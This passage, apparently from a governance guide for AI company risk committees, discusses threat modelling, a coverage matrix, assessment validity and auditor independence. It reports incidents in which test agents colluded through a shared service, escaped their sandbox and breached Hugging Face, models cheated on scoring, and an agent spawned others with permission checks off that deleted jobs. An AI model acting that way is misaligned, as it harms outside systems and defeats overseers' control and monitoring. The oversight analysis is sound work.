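Finally, the company can study incidents and near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They caught the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be far worse at another plant, but the manufacturer didn't pass his warning on to its customers. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, operators at Three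 Mile Island made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

A near miss is strong evidence of a risk because some of the steps leading to an accident have already happened. But someone has to recognize it and tell people who can act on it, and studying near misses doesn't help identify a disaster that has never come close to happening.

### How many risks to include

AI companies look for catastrophic risks mainly through threat modeling, which means working out who might use a model to cause harm and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* recommends combining two approaches. Analysts start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might enable it. They also start from a model's abilities and ask what harm those might lead to. Companies draw on forecasts, expert workshops, exercises and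 the history of similar technologies. Some also look for new dangers by studying how customers use released models.

A company's safety framework includes only a few of the risks identified. The Forum describes four features that make a risk suitable for inclusion: the model creates marginal risk, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen very quickly or be impossible to reverse. The frameworks of the Forum's members all include at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking, and AI systems that act harmfully on their own.

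Companies have good reasons to keep the list short. A safety framework can require a company to stop developing a model, which would be far out of proportion to most of the problems AI causes, and companies have other policies for those. Staff who have to track many catastrophic risks may not track any of them well. The Forum also warns against too much speculation, since companies have little evidence about how these harms would unfold.

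However, a danger that nobody has studied has no credible path to harm yet, so it stays off the list, and nobody studies it because it isn't listed. The Forum also notes that AI frameworks focus on misuse more than other industries' risk management does. In aviation, for example, the main concern is unintentional failure. An AI company that spends most of its effort on threats from terrorists and criminals is more likely to overlook harm from its own mistakes.

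The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a wider search and names four risks that every signatory must assess. Three are similar to the Forum's. The fourth is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory must then look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to take into account research, incidents, near misses and information from the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules. For each possible risk, it considers the nature of the harm, such as how fast it would spread, and what might cause it. The code lists 37 possible causes, from a model's ability to evade oversight to poor security in the company's infrastructure. The signatory decides which risks count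 as systemic, writes scenarios for them, and describes this process in a report to the AI Office. It must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behavior.

Samwald and colleagues justify this partly with the precautionary principle. Where there is too little data for a complete assessment, they want companies to consider where the technology is heading as well as what it has already done. But a company can satisfy the duty to look further without learning much. "Society as a whole" covers nearly everything, so the company can list a great many risks and then conclude that only the four required ones meet the legal definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market.

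The two approaches can lead to different results, as they do for manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and left it to other company policies, but it still has to assess manipulation for the EU because it signed the code.

A committee can combine the two approaches by having staff search for risks as widely as the code requires and then applying the strictest rules, including a possible halt, to a few of them. Each risk left out of the framework should have a named owner and a different policy that covers it, because otherwise no one may be responsible for it. The Forum's four features can help decide which risks go into the framework, but staff shouldn't use them to decide which risks to look for.

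### A coverage matrix

Unlike a list of harms, a coverage matrix shows who or what could cause each harm and at what stage of a model's life. The rows are the possible sources of harm and the columns are the stages. Here a *user* is anyone the company allows to use the model, and an *insider* is an employee or contractor who abuses access to the company's systems. An *accident* is harm that no person or model was trying to bring about.

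This is how the staff of the company in the grid example might fill in the matrix for cyberattacks. All the entries are invented.

| Source of harm | Training | Evaluation | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Steals the weights from the training servers | *Empty* | Steals the weights through an employee's laptop | Steals the weights from the servers that customers use |
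| User | "No users yet" | Outside tester keeps attack code the model wrote | Employee uses the model to get into a colleague's files | Criminal uses the model against a grid |
| Insider | Engineer copies the weights | *Empty* | Employee uses an unfiltered version to attack someone | Employee turns off the filters for a friend |
| The model itself | Learns to cheat on its tasks | *Empty* | Deletes files it had no permission to touch | Attacks a system its user never mentioned |
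| Accident | Faulty scoring rewards dangerous behavior | *Empty* | *Empty* | An update disables the filters |

Four of the five empty cells are in the evaluation column. Staff can easily overlook the risks of evaluation because they think of it as a way to find danger and forget that the tests themselves can be dangerous. In a hacking test, for example, the company removes the filters from its most capable model and tells it to break into something.

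The staff can fill each cell by describing one plausible case. An outside attacker could break into the test servers, which may have weaker security than the ones customers use. An insider on the testing team could sell the unfiltered model's attack code. The model could leave the test environment and attack a real company. In the accident row, an engineer could type the wrong address into a test, and the model would then attack a real system while following its instructions. During internal deployment, an employee could accidentally give the model access to a customer's network.

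The entry "No users yet" may also be wrong. If the company trains new models on customers' conversations, a customer could plant harmful material in those conversations and affect a model before it has any users. People from outside the team should check any cell marked as not applicable.

The matrix does not show harms that begin in one cell and end in another, and a cell can look complete even when its entry is weak. So for each cell, the committee should ask whether anyone has described the harm, what prevents it, what would detect it, and who can stop it.

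### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the break-in. In the matrix, this incident belongs in the row for the model itself and the column for evaluation.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several warnings the company had. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a shared software service as a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a hacking test where agents were using the same service in the same way. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

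On July 5, after the service crashed, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Agents got back onto the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

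Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a breach. OpenAI, one of its customers, asked the next day whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

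OpenAI had given this danger some thought. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and designed the controls partly to prevent uncontrolled internet access. In May 2026, a matrix that recorded only whether someone had thought about this cell would probably have shown it as filled, so the four questions are more useful.

| Question | OpenAI's position before the breach |
|---|---|
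| Has anyone described the harm? | Partly. OpenAI expected unwanted network activity, but not agents working together across separate tests |
| What prevents it? | A sandbox, connected to a software service that agents in other tests also used |
| What would detect it? | Security alerts. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests |
| Who can stop it? | On-call staff, under rules that OpenAI has since made clearer |

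The detection failure reflects worst on OpenAI, because the company already had the tool it needed. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It was already monitoring many training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it had not extended these safeguards to tests, where it did not expect trouble. However, OpenAI made the estimate itself, for monitors it had improved after it knew what to look for.

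It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, whoever wanted the test to continue on June 27 would have had the burden of proof.

Factors in other cells of the matrix contributed too. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some agents for cheating by exploiting flaws in their surroundings. Some of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Staff who looked only at the model's behavior during the test would have missed both factors.

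An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring system worked so that they could trick it. A red team working with one copy of the model could not have seen this, because the agents did things together that none could have done alone.

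These investigators didn't examine the failure of oversight. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes as outside the investigators' agreement with the company. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The account of who missed which warning therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

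METR has since called for deeper investigations into the root causes and whether the planned fixes address them. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. A risk committee with its own budget could commission one and choose the questions itself. After this breach, the committee should first ask why nobody connected the warnings from May and June, and who approved restarting the tests on July 7.

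### Did anyone see it coming?

The public documents came close to describing this danger. The code's list of possible causes includes models that collude with other models, access to tools, and poor infrastructure security, and its definition of insider threats covers AI models. A company that checked these causes against every stage of a model's life could have anticipated something like the July breach. But the code's main warning about evaluation is that giving testers extra access can put the model's security at risk, rather than that the model could harm others.

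The Forum's account of how companies identify risks does not mention that the companies' own tests could cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development only for a Critical model, so the company could run a hacking test without those safeguards on a less capable research model that it never planned to release.

In the weeks after the OpenAI breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's models had breached three organizations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, so the public did not learn of the earliest of these tests for at least three months.

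Every company that tests its models' hacking abilities should now list this risk in its register. OpenAI learned of the breach at Hugging Face before it knew its own agents were involved, so each company's committee should also have staff search past test records for signs that the same thing has already happened there. Signatories of the code already have to consider incidents and near misses involving similar models. The committee can set a deadline for the search, perhaps 30 days after a rival's disclosure, and withhold approval for new hacking tests until it has the results.

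## Checking that the assessment methods are sound

An assessment can cover every serious danger and still be badly wrong about the size of one. In the grid example, the staff reported that their filters would block nine attempts in ten, but testers had spent only an afternoon trying to get past them. Few directors could run a better test, but they can ask how the staff arrived at the number, who checked it, and whether anyone needed the risk to look low. JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 after nobody pressed these questions hard enough about a new way of measuring risk.

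### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rival traders called one of the office's London employees the London Whale. The bank limited the office's bets partly by capping their value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss that the office should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty.

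In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for several days. The office had been developing a new formula for calculating value-at-risk, and the bank approved it at the end of the month. According to a 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee, the office's value-at-risk then fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders' bets were as dangerous as before, but the office was now well within its limit, and the traders kept adding to their bets.

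JPMorgan's own investigation found that staff ran the new formula in spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One calculation divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the market look about half as volatile as it was. In May the bank went back to the old formula and corrected the office's average figure for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

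Other warnings included the office's breaches of its various risk limits, which the Senate subcommittee counted at more than 330 in the first four months of the year. But a committee should be most suspicious of a new method when it replaces one that was about to stop an activity, especially if the people carrying out that activity developed the replacement.

AI companies can't avoid new assessment methods, because models become too capable for the old tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, with models scoring too near the top to be told apart. When a method changes, the committee can require staff to report the old and new results side by side for six months, and to explain any large difference before anyone uses the new number to approve a release.

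### What bank regulators expected

US bank regulators had published SR 11-7, their guidance on this kind of mistake, nine months before JPMorgan approved its formula. SR 11-7 defines a "model" as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a value-at-risk formula, so an AI company that borrows the guidance should apply it to its evaluations and risk calculations.

SR 11-7 told banks to check a method's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions suit its purpose. It also told them to monitor the method in use, to confirm that the data were right and every part was working, and to carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the method's predictions with what later happened. Finally, it called for effective challenge, which it said requires reviewers to have an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get them fixed.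 JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to call the manual spreadsheets prone to error, but they approved the formula before the office had fixed the problem.

The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It still covers conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis. But according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, though the regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use them. Neither version ever applied to AI companies, but the ideas in SR 11-7 are worth borrowing because they lead to good questions.

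### Does the test measure what the threshold names?

A capability threshold usually describes something a person or model could do in the world, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. A test measures something easier, such as how many virology questions the model answers correctly. Staff should compare the threshold's wording with a description of the test and list every difference.

In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan describes Anthropic's advice on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Anthropic's example is a test that counts how often a model refuses to talk about suicide. A model that always refuses would get a perfect score without helping people who need it. Anthropic also warns that small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged, can change the results.

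The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a more realistic test in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is much more relevant to a threshold about poorly defended companies than to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is about well-protected systems.

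Even a good test can produce very different results depending on how staff score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If a company had set a capability threshold of 40 hours, Sol would have been below it under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two.

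The right scoring rule depends on what the company is worried about. If it wants to know whether a model can do long research projects, it should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is useless. If it fears that the model will break rules to reach a goal, the cheating is evidence of that, and the time horizon matters much less. Sol's results support the claim that it can do some work that would take a skilled person more than a day, but they provide almost no evidence about its upper limit. A committee should have staff choose the scoring rule before the test, because once the results are in, everyone will know which rule would permit the launch.

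A model's measured time horizon also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a success rate of 50 percent, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The 80 percent figure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work. The company should also worry about criminals who can retry after each failure, even if the model succeeds well below 50 percent of the time.

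### Did the testers draw out the model's full ability?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring the ability out. They may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. They may also have tested a version that refuses dangerous requests, which measures the safeguards, so testers need a version without safeguards to measure ability. If thieves could steal the weights, testers also need to retrain the model as a thief might.

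According to Ryan, Anthropic's advice includes testing long conversations, because a person can get harmful information from a model by escalating gradually. A model may respond safely to the first message but provide harmful information by the fifth. Single-message tests would miss this, however many times staff ran them.

An estimate that was too low is also why OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

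Directors can ask for a chart of test scores against testers' effort. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, they had not found the model's limit. The committee can also pay a second team to spend two weeks on the same test without seeing the first team's methods. If the first team got the model to solve 20 percent of the tasks and the second gets it to solve 45 percent, the company should raise its estimate of the model's ability and assume that attackers, who have much longer, will do even better.

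### Is the sample large enough?

Suppose staff run a model 30 times in a test environment it could escape from, and it never tries. If the true rate of attempts were *p*, the chance of 30 runs without one would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence, the model might still try to escape in nearly one run out of ten. After 300 runs without an attempt, the upper limit on the rate is about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs closely approximates this limit.

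A rate of 1 percent can still be far too high. If employees start 100,000 runs a day, that rate would mean 1,000 escape attempts a day. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, staff would need about 3,000 runs without an attempt.

The table applies the same reasoning to other results. It gives a one-sided upper limit where there were no successes and a two-sided range elsewhere.

| Successes | Observed rate | True rates consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
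|---|---|---|
| 0 in 30 | 0% | Up to 9.5% |
| 0 in 300 | 0% | Up to 1% |
| 2 in 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 20 in 200 | 10% | 6% to 15% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 19 in 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |

Mythos Preview completed AISI's attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and one success would have been enough to show that it can. If a threshold depends only on whether a model *can* do something, ten runs may be enough. They are a poor basis for a risk calculation, which depends on the success rate, because that rate could plausibly be 7 percent or 65 percent, and these lead to very different estimates. Even the low figure isn't reassuring if attackers can keep trying. At 7 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, and at 30 percent they give a 97 percent chance.

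Small samples are much worse at showing that a model won't do something, or that one model is safer than another. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted without authorization in 19 of 20 runs of a simulated research task. That is strong evidence about this task, but the researchers chose scenarios to find failures, and they warn that 20 runs per model can't support a general safety ranking.

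In the grid example, "nine attempts in ten" might mean that testers made 20 attempts and 2 got past the filters. The true share that gets past could be from 1 to 32 percent. Before safeguards, the risk was 2 percent a year, so the residual risk could be from about 0.02 to 0.6 percent. The company's limit of 0.1 percent is inside that range, so the staff can't tell whether they have met it. If testers made 200 attempts and 20 got past, the residual risk would be between 0.12 and 0.3 percent, and the staff would know the filters were too weak.

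These ranges assume that the test runs resemble what the company is worried about. If one tester who knows five tricks makes two hundred attempts, the results mostly measure how well those five tricks work, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. A larger sample also doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently, so staff should report whether they checked for this.

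### What a laboratory trial can support

The best experiment so far on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology has the same problem with small numbers. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. They randomly assigned participants to use AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core series, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

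The trial had only nine successes in total. By a standard calculation, AI could have made novices anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8 times as successful. An executive could truthfully tell the committee that the trial found no significant benefit from AI, even though it did not rule out a large one.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A committee can't compare this estimate directly with the largest tolerable multiplier in the earlier worked example, which was 3 without safeguards, because that multiplier was for a whole attack and the 1.4 is for one task. If an attack needs five such tasks and AI helps equally with each, the multiplier for the attack is 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. This calculation is crude, since AI may help a lot with one task and hardly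 at all with another, and the trial itself found no such gain across the whole series.

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't enable most novices to do this work, but it can't show that this is still true of the models of late 2026. It also included nobody with expert training, so it has little bearing on thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2. A company that cites the trial for a new model is assuming that a year of progress made no difference, and the committee should ask for evidence of that.

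### Has anyone compared the method with outcomes?

A bank can compare its value-at-risk with its actual losses every day. If value-at-risk is set at the loss the bank expects to exceed on one trading day in twenty, losses should exceed it about 12 or 13 times in a year of 250 trading days. If they exceed it 40 times, the formula underestimates the risk. An AI company can't check its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe this way, because the check would require catastrophes to happen.

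The committee can check the smaller predictions that a risk estimate depends on. For example, staff can predict a new model's test scores before they train it, how long outsiders will need to get past its filters, or how many abusive accounts the monitors will catch in a month. They should write the predictions down and bring the results to the committee a few months later. If staff predicted that each of the last three sets of filters would hold for six months, and outsiders got past each one within a week, directors have reason to doubt the fourth prediction.

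Staff surveys particularly need this kind of check. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging the effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the previous year, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but using the first to predict the second would have produced a large overestimate.

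Companies should also check that their safeguards are running. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on some of the company's traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026 without knowing about the gap. It later raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

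More testing of the classifiers would not have helped, because some traffic never reached them. Staff could probably have found the gap by sending a forbidden request through every route to the model each day and checking that something blocked it. This is what SR 11-7 calls monitoring. The work is dull and needs little expertise in AI, and a risk committee should ask for proof that someone is doing it.

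### Anthropic's Risk Reports

To check an assessment, a risk committee can ask who reviewed it and what the reviewers could see. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best public material for answering these questions, because outsiders have reviewed several parts of them. In these reports, the company rates each kind of risk from its models and argues that the danger is acceptable. The second report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long.

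Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating of the risk from misaligned models with eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient. It then lists limitations. This structure helps a committee because a director can ask which claim would change the rating if it were false, then spend most of the meeting on that one. She should also ask what probability the staff mean by "somewhat unlikely", since two directors may read the phrase very differently.

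Anthropic also has Claude, its own AI model, review the argument. Claude may catch errors that a tired employee would miss, but a company can't count a review by its own product as independent.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the pilot stage, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

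In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

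METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report.

METR's finding that Anthropic's method didn't work matters more to a committee than its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion. The evidence that persuaded METR came partly from several months of people using the model, but directors have to decide before a release, when this evidence doesn't exist. Directors who read only METR's conclusion would have thought the method worked. So a reviewer should say separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the staff's argument establishes it.

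### A conclusion that depends on a rounding choice

METR published two reviews of the August report. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. thezvi summarizes it as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

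The November review was much deeper. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. One issue was whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

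Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to be sure that a figure of 1.97 is below 2. METR's estimate of how much faster the capability scores were growing, the 1.9 mentioned above, had a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so the result was "not ruled out" in the terms suggested earlier.

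METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public couldn't have found this out alone, but a board committee can read both the public and private versions. It should ask staff to list the places where the public text is more confident than the private one. If the differences all make the company look safer, the directors have found a problem that statistical tests would not reveal.

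Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to KSL, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress everywhere is part of the danger. But the company that benefits from the secrecy also decided what to remove. The same problem had hardly arisen earlier in the year in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had removed nothing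 important to its conclusions.

### Who counts as independent?

The White House Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't define independence. *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune (Desai, 2026), calls this a critical gap. The Accord doesn't specify who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both comply even if their assessments differ greatly in quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods, let others review the quality of their work, and be accredited where appropriate.

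Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so rules like those she proposes would probably bring her firm customers. But her best argument, that a firm shouldn't assess controls it helped design, doesn't depend on accreditation. American law has applied much the same rule to financial auditors since 2002, after Enron's auditor had earned large consulting fees from Enron.

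METR has a different kind of conflict. It takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but the companies give it access to their models and free computing credits. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

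A month after Gyges wrote this, Anthropic gave METR better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove some information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Anthropic is also creating two lower tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less access but can also publish freely, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

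These terms address the worry that Anthropic could suppress an unwelcome finding, but METR is still close to the people it assesses. Anthropic's comparison with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks is too generous, because a bank can't send its examiners away.

Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent auditor would lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims about this that an auditor could verify. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting standards, but an evaluator of AI risk has to rely heavily on judgment. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop.

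Much of the work doesn't need new science, though Cotra is right about the hardest questions. An assurance firm can check whether the classifiers ran on all traffic, whether testers made as many attempts as they reported, and whether anyone approved an exception. Such a firm would have been a good choice for finding Anthropic's eleven-month gap, but it would be a poor choice for judging whether a model's test scores rule out a dangerous ability. For that the company needs researchers who understand frontier models, and for now it has to accept that many of them know people at AI companies.

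A committee can therefore hire both and give them separate tasks. Directors should choose the reviewers and set the scope, because a company that sets the scope can get a favorable report from an honest reviewer by leaving out the worst risk. Each person working on the review should disclose shares, recent jobs, job offers, and close relationships with company staff, and step aside from work where those ties are too close. The contract should list what the company can remove from a published report. Management should need the committee's approval to end a reviewer's access early.

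The review also has to arrive early enough to affect decisions. METR's November assessment was nearly four months too late to affect how Anthropic used its July models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review but had not used it when Anthropic published its August report. A standing requirement would be more reliable because nobody would have to remember to request a review. For any model that has crossed a capability threshold, or may have, the committee should receive the outside review and management's written answer to each serious criticism before it votes.

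## What a cybersecurity subcommittee would oversee

At an AI company, "cybersecurity" can refer to three dangers. Someone may steal the company's models or research secrets. Customers may use a model to hack other people. The company's own AI agents may access systems without permission. At a bank or a retailer, the word mostly means preventing theft. A subcommittee whose charter lists only "cybersecurity" may therefore spend all its time on theft while the other directors believe it is overseeing all three dangers.

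### Theft, misuse and the company's own agents

The head of security manages the risk of theft. The main target is the model's weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with the cost of running a stolen model, which might be less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

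Research secrets are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 methods of attack and notes that an employee can give some secrets away in a brief conversation. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. They may need only customer accounts to do this.

To oversee the risk of model theft, a director needs to know how many people can copy the weights, where every copy is, and what happened the last time the company paid someone to try to steal them. The threshold is a level of security that rises with the model's abilities.

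A different team, often called safeguards, deals with customers who misuse a model. It runs the filters, investigates suspicious accounts and bans abusive ones. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. Directors also need to know what each serious abuser achieved before the ban, because a rise in the number of bans could mean either more abuse or better detection.

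She also needs evidence about long campaigns, because many individual requests in an attack look harmless. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, attackers have hijacked customers' accounts and used them against those customers. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests together, so a refusal rate for single requests would not cover them.

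OpenAI's thresholds for misuse are its High and Critical levels, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. Even a good threshold can direct attention to the wrong risk. OpenAI's Critical level is largely about finding unknown flaws, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that the greater danger is attackers working faster and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack. A model well below Critical can help attackers do this.

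Often no single manager is responsible for the third danger. Researchers start the agents, engineers build the sandboxes, and alignment staff train the models and look for bad behavior. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't check because it wasn't logging the employee's AI use.

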